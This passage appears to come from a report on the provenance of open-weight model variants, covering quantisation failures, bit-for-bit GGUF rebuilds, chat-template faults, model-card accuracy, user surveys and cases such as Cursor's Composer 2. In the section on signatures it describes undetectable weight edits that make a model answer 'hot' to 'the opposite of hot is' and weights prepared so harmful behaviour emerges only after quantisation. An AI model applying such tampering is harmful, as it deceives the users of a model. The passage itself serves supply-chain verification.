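For the current version, Patodiya tested the recipe. Five of the seven files matched Ollama's copies exactly when rebuilt without calibration data, so they had not been corrupted and the quantisation software had worked as intended. Adding an importance matrix, which is computed from calibration data, raised the number of tasks Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved from zero to between 76 and 113 of the 164 (46% to 69%) at three quantisation levels.

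The correct diagnosis matters because it leads to a different repair. A publisher who thinks a file is damaged will convert the model again, but repeating this conversion would have given Ollama the same useless file every time.

This finding is compatible with that of Jiang and colleagues, who compared different calibration texts at 4 bits and saw almost no effect from the choice. Patodiya tested calibration against no calibration, at lower precision.

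Even so, nobody could have predicted the failures from the recipe alone. A smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights, still worked after the same uncalibrated quantisation, even though Zhou and colleagues' averages show that small models usually lose more from quantisation. If Ollama had disclosed that it used no importance matrix, users would have had a good reason to test the 3-bit file or choose another one, but they would still have had to run it to find out whether it worked.

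The seven files are 2.3% of those tested. That rate applies to small code-writing models in one library, and the tasks cover only Python. A file that had lost a tenth of its accuracy would easily pass the screening test. Patodiya also gave 49 other tasks to ten randomly chosen files that had passed the screening and found none broken, but with so few files, the share of missed failures could still be as high as 28%. The screening test took a median of 30 seconds per file on an ordinary graphics card, so a publisher could easily run it before every release.

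### Rebuilding popular files bit for bit

Patodiya's rebuilds succeeded partly because the recipe had so few inputs. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked how many popular GGUF files an outsider could rebuild bit for bit from published information. Developers of ordinary software already do such rebuilds on a large scale. Debian's automatic tests, for example, exactly reproduce over 96% of the packages in one release.

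Liu and Tsai treat a quantised file, Q, as the output of a process, T:

Q = T(W, recipe, calibration, other files; environment)

Here is what each input would be for the 4-bit file that the invented volunteer pennyweight made from Northgate's Tenancy-8B:

| Input | Meaning | Pennyweight's file |
|---|---|---|
| W | The weights before quantisation | The 3 March version of Tenancy-8B |
| Recipe | The number format for each matrix | Q4_K_M, plus any exceptions |
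| Calibration | The importance matrix | Computed from 500 chunks of housing judgments |
| Other files | Tokenizer, chat template and metadata | Northgate's, if pennyweight left them alone |
| Environment | Software version, compiler, processor and arithmetic settings | llama.cpp build b8100, on an unknown computer |

If the outsider knows all five inputs and can reproduce them, they can quantise the weights again and compare hashes. Only one output is possible in that case, so a mismatch means that the published file is not what its publisher claims. If the environment is unknown, several outputs are consistent with the publisher's claim, and a mismatch does not show that the claim is false.

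Liu and Tsai selected the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and examined one file from each of the 198 that contained GGUF weights. Under their protocol, a file passed only if an outsider could obtain its source weights and any importance matrix, and if its publisher had recorded the software version and the build environment. None of the 198 files passed.

A score of zero was almost inevitable, because GGUF has no standard field for the build environment. Their other counts are more informative:

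| What outsiders can find | Repositories, out of 198 |
|---|---|
| Source weights and any recorded importance matrix | 148 |
| The same, with full-precision weights in the repository itself | 111 |
| The llama.cpp release, on the model card | 19 |
| The compiler, processor type or arithmetic setting used for the build | 0 |

The figure of 148 is generous. For a quantised fine-tune, the weights of the fine-tune's parent can count as the source. Files without a calibration record also count as uncalibrated, although llama.cpp's quantisation tool has an option to hide that record. Of the 19 cards that state the release, 18 come from two publishers whose standard templates include it.

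### The two missing inputs

To find out how much the gaps matter, Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files, a 4-bit and an 8-bit version of each of four Qwen models. They chose files from bartowski, who discloses the full-precision weights, the importance matrix and the llama.cpp release, which is more than most publishers disclose. Using only this information, they reproduced one of the eight.

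One missing input was the format of each matrix. The model card names only the preset, "Q4_K_M", which assigns these formats, but bartowski had overridden it for the three newer models, keeping some matrices at 32 bits and storing others at 5, 6 or 8. A rebuilder can copy the actual formats from the header of the finished file, which lists them all.

The other was a compiler setting for calculations of the form a × b + c. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.11 × 1.11 − 1.23. If it rounds the product first, it gets 1.23 − 1.23 = 0. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 1.2321 − 1.23 = 0.0021. The second approach is called floating-point contraction. By default, the newer llama.cpp builds used it on the test's ARM computer, an Apple machine, but not on the x86 computer, the type with an Intel or AMD processor.

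The differences are far smaller in real arithmetic, but llama.cpp's quantiser tries several scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest error. When two scales have nearly equal errors, a tiny difference can change which one it keeps, and then the codes for the whole block may change.

The 4-bit version of Qwen3.5-0.8B has 335 tensors (the matrices and other arrays that store its weights). The table shows how many of them came out identical:

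| | Preset from the model card | Formats copied from the file's header |
|---|---|---|
| With contraction (ARM default) | 140 | 193 |
| Without contraction | 260 | 335 |

With both inputs supplied, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of the eight files on the x86 computer and five on the ARM computer. Two of the ARM failures were trivial, because the differences were in the codes for all-zero blocks in one tensor of each file, and these codes restore to the same values. The 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B, the oldest model in the test, failed on both computers. Its llama.cpp release adapts the quantisation code to the processor of the computer that compiles it, and none of the six configurations they tried produced a matching file.

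Someone willing to guess the environment can therefore reproduce at least three of the 198 popular files, but nobody has measured how many of the others can be reproduced.

Liu and Tsai recomputed the importance matrix with the same text and llama.cpp release as the publisher, but did not get the same result. All 186 entries differed from the original, typically by about 0.0055%, and quantising with the new matrix changed 141 of the 335 tensors. So the note suggested for pennyweight's model card, with its exact build number and description of the calibration text, would help users judge the file but wouldn't let anyone reproduce it. For that, pennyweight would also have to upload the importance matrix, list the format of each weight matrix and record the compiler settings.

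These differences should not make a file noticeably worse. Liu and Tsai compared two untampered 4-bit builds of a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, one with contraction and one without. Their perplexities, which measure how badly a model predicts text, were 10.744 and 10.750, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. An exact match still matters because it lets outsiders detect tampering.

### What a signature proves

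Some publishers now sign their models cryptographically. NVIDIA, for example, signs every model it publishes in its own catalogue. A valid signature proves that a file came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since.

A valid signature doesn't prove how the signer made the file. Suppose Northgate signs the 16-bit Tenancy-8B and pennyweight signs the 4-bit version. Both signatures can be valid even if pennyweight quantised a different model or altered some weights in the process. To check that the 4-bit file came from Northgate's weights, somebody has to quantise those weights again and compare the result with pennyweight's file.

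Without exact rebuilds, a checker has to judge whether the differences between two files come from tampering. Liu and Tsai found that in the same 1.5-billion-weight model, about two million small, randomly placed changes would pass as ordinary differences caused by using different computers. Deliberately chosen changes are even harder to notice. The researchers slightly altered the stored values for a single token so that the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical tests detected the edit.

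One proposal is that whoever quantises a model should sign a list of all the inputs and their hashes. Independent rebuilders would then repeat the work and publish the results in a public log, so that ordinary users wouldn't have to. Rebuilding would be much easier if llama.cpp produced identical output on different computers by default. A proposed change that turns off floating-point contraction would achieve this for most formats, but the project had not accepted it as of September 2026.

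A perfect match confirms only that the file is the result of the stated inputs. Patodiya's five rebuilt files matched exactly but were useless for programming. Attackers can also prepare a model's weights so that harmful behaviour appears only after quantisation, and a rebuild will reproduce that behaviour. Liu and Tsai tested only llama.cpp's quantisation, which runs on ordinary processors. They expect exact rebuilds to be harder for methods such as GPTQ and AWQ, which run on graphics processors.

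### Faulty tokenizers and chat templates

A model file with good weights can still give bad answers if the program running it feeds it the wrong input. One cause is the pre-tokenizer, a set of rules that cuts text into rough pieces before the tokenizer turns them into tokens. These rules differ between model families. If a model learned arithmetic from numbers cut into groups of three digits, and the program cuts them into single digits, the model receives sequences it rarely saw in training.

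For a long time, llama.cpp split text incorrectly for the large class of models with "BPE" tokenizers. Patodiya quotes a maintainer as saying the splitting was wrong "in almost all cases" before April 2024, and notes that the fault had spread to files in Ollama's library. llama.cpp's *llama : improve BPE pre-processing + LLaMA 3 and Deepseek support* (2024) fixed this by adding a header field that identifies the right rules.

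Older files lack this field, and the repair couldn't add it to copies already in circulation. When llama.cpp loads one of these files, it falls back on default rules and prints a warning in capital letters that output quality will suffer, and advises regenerating the file. Someone who uses the model through another application may never see that warning. The conversion date and software version are therefore worth recording even when the weights are fine.

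Two community files of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B show how hard such problems can be to diagnose. Both predate the fix, and neither contains a chat template. In the first version of *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya reports these scores on the 15 screening tasks:

| File | Nvidia graphics card | Apple laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Q3_K_M | 5 | 13 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 15 |

Both computers used the same version of Ollama and the same template, which Patodiya had supplied. On the Nvidia card, the files scored similarly poorly without any template (6 and 4), so the template doesn't explain the failure there. Wrong cutting rules ought to cause trouble on both computers. That version of the study doesn't establish the cause. A publisher who tested these files only on a MacBook could honestly have reported that they worked.

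Chat templates cause similar trouble. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that using the wrong template, or none, makes a model perform significantly worse. Even a missing newline or an extra space at the end can do significant damage, according to *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). Laguna's developers therefore check during training that the public template reproduces, character for character, the text the model is trained on.

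Users can receive the wrong chat template even when the publisher of a variant has supplied the right one. In *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user describes downloading a quantised version of Google's Gemma 4 from Hugging Face through Ollama. The GGUF file contained the full template, but Hugging Face also sent Ollama a separate 159-byte template, which Ollama used instead. This shorter template had places for a system instruction, the user's message and the model's answer, but none for describing external tools.

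The user saw the same problem with files from several publishers. Someone in the thread suggested that Hugging Face's automatic translation between two template languages caused it, which is plausible but only a guess. A simple conversation might have seemed fine with the short template. Anyone who checked the GGUF header against the original model would have found nothing wrong, because the fault arose after the publisher had finished.

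Leaving out the chat template can improve a model's score. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) compares six models with and without their own templates on 200 maths questions, with one example in the prompt. All six did better without the template, usually by a wide margin. The template may not have helped because the example already showed the models what to do. Because the template can affect scores, a benchmark score on a model card is hard to interpret unless the publisher says whether the test used it.

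### Checking the claims on model cards

The fullest check of published scores covers much smaller models. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) tested the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. Developers usually make such classifiers by fine-tuning a general language model. About 60% of the model cards gave no score. Of the models with a usable score, about 88% scored worse in the researchers' tests than their cards reported.

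Kadasi and colleagues' conclusion that these publishers overstate their models' performance is too harsh. Hardly any of the cards described the test data in enough detail, so the researchers substituted standard datasets from similar fields, such as tweets, product reviews and financial news. A model might score 0.85 on hotel reviews and 0.70 on tweets, and its publisher would have done nothing wrong by reporting the first figure. Some of the researchers' own scores were probably too high, because they tested on complete datasets, including the parts meant for training, and some of the models had been trained on those datasets.

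The study gives better evidence that scores on model cards don't carry over to new text. The researchers collected 1,000 Reddit comments, mostly political, and had four students label them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' scores averaged 0.74 on their cards and 0.41 on the Reddit comments. The students agreed only moderately, which suggests the comments were difficult even for people. Still, users need to know what text a score came from to judge whether it is relevant.

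For 23% of the models, the annotators couldn't tell which output meant "positive" and which meant "negative", because the models returned labels such as "LABEL_0" with no explanation.

A complete model card was only a weak sign of an accurate model. The correlation between completeness and accuracy was at most 0.23, compared with 0.62 between completeness and popularity.

Model cards also imply that their example code will run. *Understanding the Executability of Example Code in Hugging Face Model Cards*, by Yao and Zhao, studies whether it does. With variants, code that runs can still test the wrong model. If pennyweight copies Northgate's model card without editing it, the example will download and run the 16-bit Tenancy-8B instead of pennyweight's variant, without an error to alert the user.

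### Models that a company runs for its customers

Many people use open models without downloading them. They send requests to a hosting company, which runs the model on its own computers. The company can quantise the model to save money without telling its customers, who have no file to inspect, hash or rebuild.

Patodiya cites three efforts to check such services from outside: *Model Equality Testing* (2025), by Gao, Liang and Guestrin; *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), by Cai, Shi and colleagues; and the Kimi Vendor Verifier (2026), from Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. The basic method is to send the same prompts to the hosting company and to a trusted copy of the published model, and compare the answers. Because models' output is often partly random, a tester may need many answers to each prompt and a statistical test to decide whether the two sets could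 have come from the same model.

Blagojevich and Sunderland's counts of changed answers for the larger Clef model suggest how many prompts this takes. With 100 questions, a tester would expect three or four changed answers from a Q4_K_M version and perhaps one from restarting the server, which is too small a difference to tell them apart. With 2,000 questions, the tester would expect 70 and at most 18, which is an obvious difference. A Q8_0 version changes hardly more answers than the noisiest restart, so a tester who doesn't know what software the company runs would have trouble detecting it.

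A clear difference still doesn't prove that the company quantised the model. A faulty chat template, like the short one for Gemma 4, or an outdated copy of the weights would also change the answers. The tester can show that customers aren't getting the published model's behaviour, but has to ask the company why.

A company that wants to prove what it runs has better options, such as TOPLOC, a 2025 scheme that Liu and Tsai point to. TOPLOC condenses the model's intermediate calculations into a short code that can reveal a change in the model, its precision or the prompt. A customer would need the company's cooperation to use it.

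## Studies of users: what people look for when they choose a variant

Some people who choose open models want to know the base model, but more care about size, documentation and the licence. Most have never traced a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent. The evidence comes mainly from interviews and surveys of small groups of volunteers, so these studies record what people say they look for. Only one experiment, with model cards, tested whether better documentation changes what people do.

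### How experienced engineers choose

For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) contacted 100 of the Hugging Face users who had published the most models, half of whom had paid accounts. They interviewed the 12 who responded, most of them engineers working with language models.

The participants described similar routines. They first decided what the model had to do and what size and speed they needed, then searched Hugging Face for candidates. They fine-tuned a few, tested them on their own task and looked for others if the results were poor. Almost all used popularity as a guide. Four chose language models partly by their training data, for example to get the right language.

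Ten of the 12 complained that details such as datasets, licences and training settings were missing. Nine had found that a model's accuracy or speed differed from its publisher's claims, and three raised security or privacy risks. Two had sometimes followed a publisher's steps with the same data, and even the same hardware, without getting the published results. Another reported wrongly named models and broken scripts.

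The paper's list of information requested by more than one participant includes dataset details, performance tables, architecture details and training logs, but not the base model. Participants commonly started from models by companies such as Google and Meta, and many of those models have no base model to disclose. Only one participant described using quantised models, so the interviews provide little evidence about how people choose among ready-made variants, which are now much more common.

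### What users want in a name

Much the same research group then asked what a model's name should contain. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *I see models being a whole other thing*, emailed 2,213 Hugging Face users, offered each participant a $10 gift card and got 108 usable responses. They compared the answers with 14,296 real names from August 2023, using a language model to sort the names into parts:

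| Part of the name | Respondents who want it | Names that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 63.9% | About 85% |
| Task | 52.8% | 32% |
| Version | 48.1% | 11% |
| Number of parameters (weights) | 42.6% | 12% |

Respondents were less interested in having training details in the name. The survey didn't offer the base model as an option, and the closest option, "architecture", doesn't identify a parent model. But when 37 respondents explained why model names differ from the names of ordinary software packages, 18 mentioned that people build new models by making small changes to existing ones.

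Fifty-two respondents also explained how they would notice a wrong name. Thirty-six read the model card or other metadata, 24 ran or inspected the model, and 11 looked at outside sources such as papers and forums. The configuration file, which one respondent called "the ultimate source of truth", can be wrong even about the architecture. NVIDIA once published the speech model Parakeet with the wrong model class in its configuration, and users spent considerable time working out why it wouldn't load properly.

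### Publishers and users in 2026

The most recent survey asked about the base model directly. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, questioned 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 software developers who use such models. These are the shares who called each kind of information critical when choosing a model:

| Information | Publishers | Users |
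|---|---|---|
| Model size | 51.2% | 40.3% |
| Base model | 48.8% | 25.0% |
| Licence | 48.8% | 34.7% |
| Documentation | 47.5% | 37.5% |
| Benchmark results | 22.0% | 26.4% |
| Download figures | 22.0% | 13.9% |
| Example code | 9.8% | 22.2% |

Publishers were about twice as likely as users to call the base model critical. That makes sense if publishers plan to modify the model and publish the result, because they would then be accountable for its origins.

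Users worried most about models performing worse than their publishers claimed, which 42.1% put among their top three risks. Only 6.3% included hidden or undocumented upstream models. Yet when asked what makes lineage hard to trace, 45.3% of users picked undocumented base models, the most common answer. Missing information about the base model evidently frustrates people who look for it, but few of them consider it a major risk beforehand.

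Only 27.9% of publishers and 31.4% of users had managed to trace a model's lineage. Ajibode and colleagues blame poor documentation rather than a lack of interest. Poor documentation must be part of the reason, but the 6.3% figure suggests that limited interest is another. Only 8.6% of users called choosing a model hard, while 40% called it easy and the rest were neutral. The researchers attribute the "easy" answers to effective workarounds, such as searching GitHub, running small tests or switching to another model. This is plausible, though some respondents may simply have had all the information they needed.

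In the survey, publishers and users also disagree about where information belongs. For example, 65.0% of publishers put evaluation results in the README file, while the largest group of users, 37.7%, expect them in the model card. Some of this disagreement comes from the wording of the options, because the README file is the model card on Hugging Face. The difference over training settings is more convincing, with 67.5% of publishers putting them in the README and 42.0% of users looking for them in a separate, reusable configuration file.

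About 64% of publishers said that deadlines often or always kept them from documenting a model fully, compared with 13% who cited competition and 10% who said that details of the base model were proprietary. These figures probably understate deliberate secrecy, because a publisher hiding a base model has little reason to answer a survey about documentation. Only about 7% of invited publishers and 5% of invited users took part.

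### What people say and what they check

None of these studies watched people choose a model, so they may miss influences that people don't report. Almost all of the 12 engineers relied on popularity, but few respondents in 2026 called download figures critical, and even fewer said so of "likes". The two groups differ, and habits may have changed, but popularity can also influence people who don't count it as a criterion. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, point out that users can sort Hugging Face's search results by downloads or likes, which makes popular models easier to find. If someone sorts this way and then compares the first five models by size and licence, popularity has already excluded thousands of others.

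Publishers in the same survey gave conflicting answers about reputation. Only 9.8% called a known organisation critical when choosing a model, but 48.0% said they rely on an organisation's reputation to verify a base model. Checking the weights or auditing the model by hand was much less common, at 24.0% of publishers and 14.7% of users. The usual check was to read the platform's tags and model cards, which would not catch a false base-model entry because the variant's publisher normally fills them in.

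People also use models that lack the documentation they ask for. When Jiang and colleagues examined Hugging Face in 2022, its ninth most downloaded model, a version of SpanBERT, had 6.9 million downloads a month and no model card.

### Running a model, predicting its quality and passing a review

"Better documentation" can refer to three different needs. Suppose a housing charity is considering pennyweight's 4-bit copy of Tenancy-8B, from the invented example. Its technician wants the file to run, its advisers want good answers about tenancy law, and its lawyer and security officer have to approve it. They need different facts about the modification:

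| Need | Base model | Method | Recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the model run | Essential for an adapter, otherwise a help with repairs | Only the storage format | No |
| Predicting its quality | Yes | Yes | Parts of it, mainly the data |
| Legal or security review | Yes, with its version and earlier ancestors | Yes | Data sources and their licences; all of it for an exact rebuild |

To run the file, the technician needs enough memory, compatible software and a correct chat template. If the template is missing, the technician can use the base model's name to look for a replacement. Nobody needs the learning rate or the training data to load a model. In the 2026 survey, most of the technical problems publishers described were of this sort, such as models that wouldn't work with their hardware or software. Users more often complained of missing documentation and disappointing results.

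The advisers can predict quality by starting from Qwen3-8B's published scores and using the method to decide which ones to distrust. For example, fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and quantising to 3 bits can ruin a small model's ability to program. Parts of the recipe also help, such as the subject of the training data or whether pennyweight used an importance matrix. But even with a complete recipe, the advisers couldn't work out how often the file gives correct advice. They would learn more about that from pennyweight's test on 400 tenancy questions than from all the training settings.

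The lawyer and the security officer depend most on lineage. The lawyer has to find the licence of every ancestor. What else the lawyer has to check depends on the modification method, because a merge has several parents and fine-tuning brings in new data. The security officer needs exact versions to tell whether a flaw found later affects the charity's copy. In the 2026 survey, publishers and users gave legal compliance as a main reason for tracing lineage. But when they suspected a flaw in a base model, they relied more on testing their own model or application than on tracing dependencies.

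### What reviewers ask for

Rajbahadur and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners for the SPDX standard between 2022 and mid-2023, without showing them the proposed fields. They recruited the practitioners, who probably cared about documentation more than most, through their own professional networks. When asked what to look for in a model, a lead data scientist listed the licence, support, training data, the demographics it covers, biases, accuracy and how the publisher tested it. The quoted answer doesn't mention a base model, although knowing the base model would help with several of these items.

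A trial at a large multinational software company in 2024 offers better evidence about reviews, because it used the checklists that the company's legal department and ethics policy already required. SPDX had a suitable field for every item. But for models from other developers, software could fill only 40% of the fields using information from Hugging Face and other online sources. A reviewer would have to find the rest by hand or approve the model without it.

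Many practitioners doubt that bills of materials will solve this. In the 2026 survey, 60% of publishers and 34.7% of users expected resistance to compulsory SPDX records, and no user chose this requirement as beneficial. Publishers objected to the work of tracking every data source, while users feared that automatic tools would fill the records with errors. Users preferred a compulsory model card template and a requirement to disclose the models and data a model depends on.

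Compulsory forms can still leave out information that buyers need. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, asks companies selling AI systems to complete a "FactSheet" of 23 open-ended questions. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and examined 39 completed FactSheets. The agencies wanted evidence for assessing risks, but vendors often treated the form as marketing or a low-risk obligation. Many answers lacked the detail on design and testing that the agencies needed, and the coalition's review mainly checked whether the form was complete.

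The FactSheets described finished products rather than open models, and the vendors knew that competitors might read their answers. Still, a compulsory base-model field would probably work better than most of the FactSheet's questions, because an answer such as "Qwen3-8B" is short, specific and hard to turn into advertising. Kuehnert and colleagues found FactSheets more useful for starting a conversation, where an agency can ask follow-up questions. A company buying a fine-tuned model can do the same, but someone downloading a file from an anonymous volunteer may never get a reply.

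### An experiment with model cards

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, tested whether a better model card attracts more downloads. From the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, they chose 42 that had no card or a card of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each model. The cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The researchers compared these models with 92 similar ones whose cards they did not change.

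The researchers uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart, in November 2022 and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. They divided each model's downloads by its earlier average so that the most popular models would not dominate the results. They measured the effect of the cards as the change in downloads for models with new cards minus the change for the comparison group.

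| Batch | Models with new cards | Change in their downloads | 95% confidence interval | Change in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 | +2.2% | −1.5% to +5.9% | +2.4% |
| Second | 16 | +29.0% | +10.6% to +47.5% | Not statistically significant |

The first batch shows no effect and the second shows a large one. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but it fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, so it can't easily explain why only one batch gained. The second batch had only 16 models, so a few unusual ones could have produced much of the increase. Downloads rose by an average of about 12% across all 42 models, but the batches differ so much that this figure is a poor guide to what another publisher could expect.

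Even a reliable rise in downloads wouldn't show that users trusted the models more. Wu and colleagues note that downloads include automatic retrievals by software. Across 66,909 models, the rank correlation between downloads and likes was only 0.36, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order. People also download models that they then reject, as the 12 engineers did when they tested several candidates. A new card might also attract users simply because it contains example code they can copy.

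The experiment provides even less evidence about the effect of disclosing a modification. Each card added many kinds of information at once, so the results can't show whether anyone cared about the base model or the recipe. The employee who wrote the cards presumably had only public information and couldn't reveal, say, an unpublished training set. The experiment therefore tested the value of collecting information in one place more than that of disclosing something new.

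Downloads also don't show whether people chose well. If Ollama had written on the page for its 3-bit Qwen2.5-Coder-3B files that they couldn't program, downloads would probably have fallen, even though users would have been better off. A better experiment would give people a task and several variants to choose from, tell only some of the people how each variant was made, and then test the models both groups picked.

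## Cases in which the base model was not disclosed at release

Several companies have released a variant without naming its base model, which outsiders then identified. The best-documented case is Composer 2, which the American company Cursor launched in March 2026. But some accusations have been wrong. A Saudi company that people mocked for hiding a Chinese base had named it in the announcement. A South Korean start-up accused of copying a Chinese model opened its training records to show that it hadn't.

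### Cursor's Composer 2

Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in AI, launched Composer 2 on 19 March as a model that could carry out long programming tasks by itself. Bloomberg's *AI Coding Startup Cursor Plans New Model to Rival Anthropic* (2026) described the launch as a bid to keep pace with Anthropic and OpenAI. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* (2026) reported a score of 61.3 on the company's own benchmark, up from 44.2 for Composer 1.5, and credited the improvement to its "first continued pretraining run".

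Continued pretraining means training an existing model further on a large amount of text, so Composer 2 had to have a base model, but Cursor didn't name it. As a result, readers who saw Composer 2's scores in a table next to those of its two predecessors couldn't tell how much of the gain came from Cursor's training and how much from the base model.

Customers had nothing to inspect, because Composer 2 is a variant of an open model but isn't open itself. It runs on hosted servers, and Cursor doesn't offer the weights for download. A developer called Fynn found the base by recording the editor's network traffic with a proxy, a program that passes messages between an application and a server. According to VentureBeat, one request contained this model identifier:

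```
accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast
```

Anysphere is Cursor's parent company. "kimi-k2p5" refers to Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and "rl" stands for reinforcement learning. Fynn's post about it received 2.6 million views. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for Composer 1.5 and soon did the same for Composer 2.

Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, confirmed within hours that Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's Kimi. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports him saying that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, one of Cursor's founders, called it a mistake not to have named the base at release, and the company promised to do so next time.

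In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an "authorized commercial partnership".

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 under the permissive MIT licence with one added condition. Any commercial product that uses the model or a derivative of it, and has more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5" in its user interface. Cursor had announced annualised revenue of more than $1 billion in November 2025, or over $80 million a month, so the condition would ordinarily have applied. VentureBeat suggests that Cursor may not have met it at first. However, a commercial agreement can replace the terms of a public licence, and Moonshot didn't say in its statement whether this one did. Moonshot evidently didn't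 object to the use, but that doesn't settle whether Cursor had to display the name.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) disclosed much more. It named Kimi K2.5 as the base model and listed two other Chinese open models that Cursor had considered, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Cursor's research team compared how well the candidates predicted Cursor's own code, how much they knew about programming, and how accurately they could reconstruct a file after many edits. The team also considered how efficiently each model would run.

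The team then described how they modified the model. They first trained Kimi K2.5 on a large mix of data dominated by code, mostly in sequences of 32,000 tokens and then in sequences of 256,000. Next, they briefly fine-tuned it on coding tasks. Finally, they used reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions, which updated all the weights. This account covers the base model, the method and much of the recipe, although nobody could repeat the work without the data. On 6 April, the launch post still didn't name the base model, so a customer had to open the technical report it mentioned to find out.

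*Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) reports that Composer 2.5, released on 18 May, started from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint and that Cursor's own training accounted for 85% of the total compute. If Cursor calculated both shares in the same way, its own training grew from about three times the compute of the base to almost six times. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the company is training new models from scratch, so it may not need an outside base for much longer.

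### Rakuten AI 3.0

The Japanese internet company Rakuten announced Rakuten AI 3.0 in December 2025 and released the weights in March 2026. Rakuten (2025) said the model had about 700 billion weights and scored 8.88 on a test of Japanese conversation, compared with 8.67 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Rakuten says on its website that its language models are built "internally". Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that the model came out of GENIAC, a Japanese government programme that provided some of the computing power.

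Rakuten credited "the best from the open-source community" and its own bilingual data on the model card for Rakuten AI 3.0, but didn't say which open model it had used. Users soon found the entry "deepseek_v3" in the model's config.json. King of Computer Media's *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (2026) went further and called the model a "DeepSeek V3 Rebrand" in its headline.

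The entry names only an architecture, so it is weaker evidence than the headline suggests. The model's size adds support, since Rakuten's card lists 671 billion weights, with 37 billion active for each token, and both numbers match DeepSeek V3. Rakuten could in principle have trained new weights in exactly that arrangement, but this would have been very expensive, and the reference to the open-source community fits better with starting from DeepSeek's weights. Comparing the two sets of weights would give a firmer answer. The word "rebrand" also leaves out the work Rakuten says it did afterwards, which included fine-tuning the model for conversation and following instructions.

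Even a user who accepts that the base came from DeepSeek can't tell from this entry which model it was, because DeepSeek used the same architecture for several releases, including its reasoning model, R1. Rakuten could have identified the model with one line in the "base_model" field.

### 01.AI's Yi and the renamed tensors

In November 2023 the Chinese start-up 01.AI released Yi-34B, which it presented as trained from scratch. It didn't make clear that the model used the architecture of Meta's Llama. Users noticed that the two architectures were the same except for the names of two tensors in each layer.

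Programs written for Llama look up tensors by name, so they couldn't load Yi's renamed tensors until somebody converted the files or added special code. A developer, Eric Hartford, asked 01.AI to restore Llama's names so that existing tools would work. The company replied that it had changed the names for experiments and neglected to change them back. It then published corrected files.

01.AI used Llama's architecture for Yi but trained its own weights, though people still cite Yi as a disguised copy of Llama. Yi has no base model if the term means a model whose weights were inherited. 01.AI should have disclosed that the architecture was Llama's, which would have helped users mainly by letting them run Yi with software they already had.

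### HUMAIN M3

In September 2026 an unfair story spread about HUMAIN, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. It was said that the company had launched its HUMAIN M3 model as "100% Saudi" and had admitted to a Chinese base only after people on X recognised it. 凤凰网's *惊天大瓜！中东土豪发纯血大模型，背后底座竟是MiniMax？* (2026), a Chinese account of the affair, attributes the "100% Saudi" claim to a Saudi internet user.

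That user's post gave the model's size as 428 billion weights, 23 billion of them active for each token. Researchers found the combination familiar, and the poster then explained that the model was based on M3, from the Chinese company MiniMax.

HUMAIN named MiniMax in the first sentence of its announcement, which GDN Online carried. HUMAIN had commissioned the model, and MiniMax had delivered it. HUMAIN also said that the model was "built on the MiniMax-M3 lineage" and had further pretraining on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic text. 凤凰网 describes this press release as newer than the viral post, so the boast may briefly have been the only information people had. But there is no evidence that HUMAIN meant to hide the base model.

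HUMAIN also disclosed that the first release was a preview for researchers, that safety training was unfinished, and that it planned to publish the weights later under MiniMax's licence. The word "lineage" doesn't identify the exact version that the extra training started from. 凤凰网 reports an average improvement of nine points over the original M3 on Arabic benchmarks, whereas Cursor's launch table included no comparison with its base model.

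### South Korea's national model competition

A team in South Korea's competition to develop national AI models can lose its place for using somebody else's open weights, although in most settings this is acceptable if the publisher discloses it. Digital Today reports that the Ministry of Science and ICT, which runs the competition, asked in its guidance for models whose developers had done everything from design to pretraining. A fine-tuned version of a foreign model didn't qualify, however well it performed.

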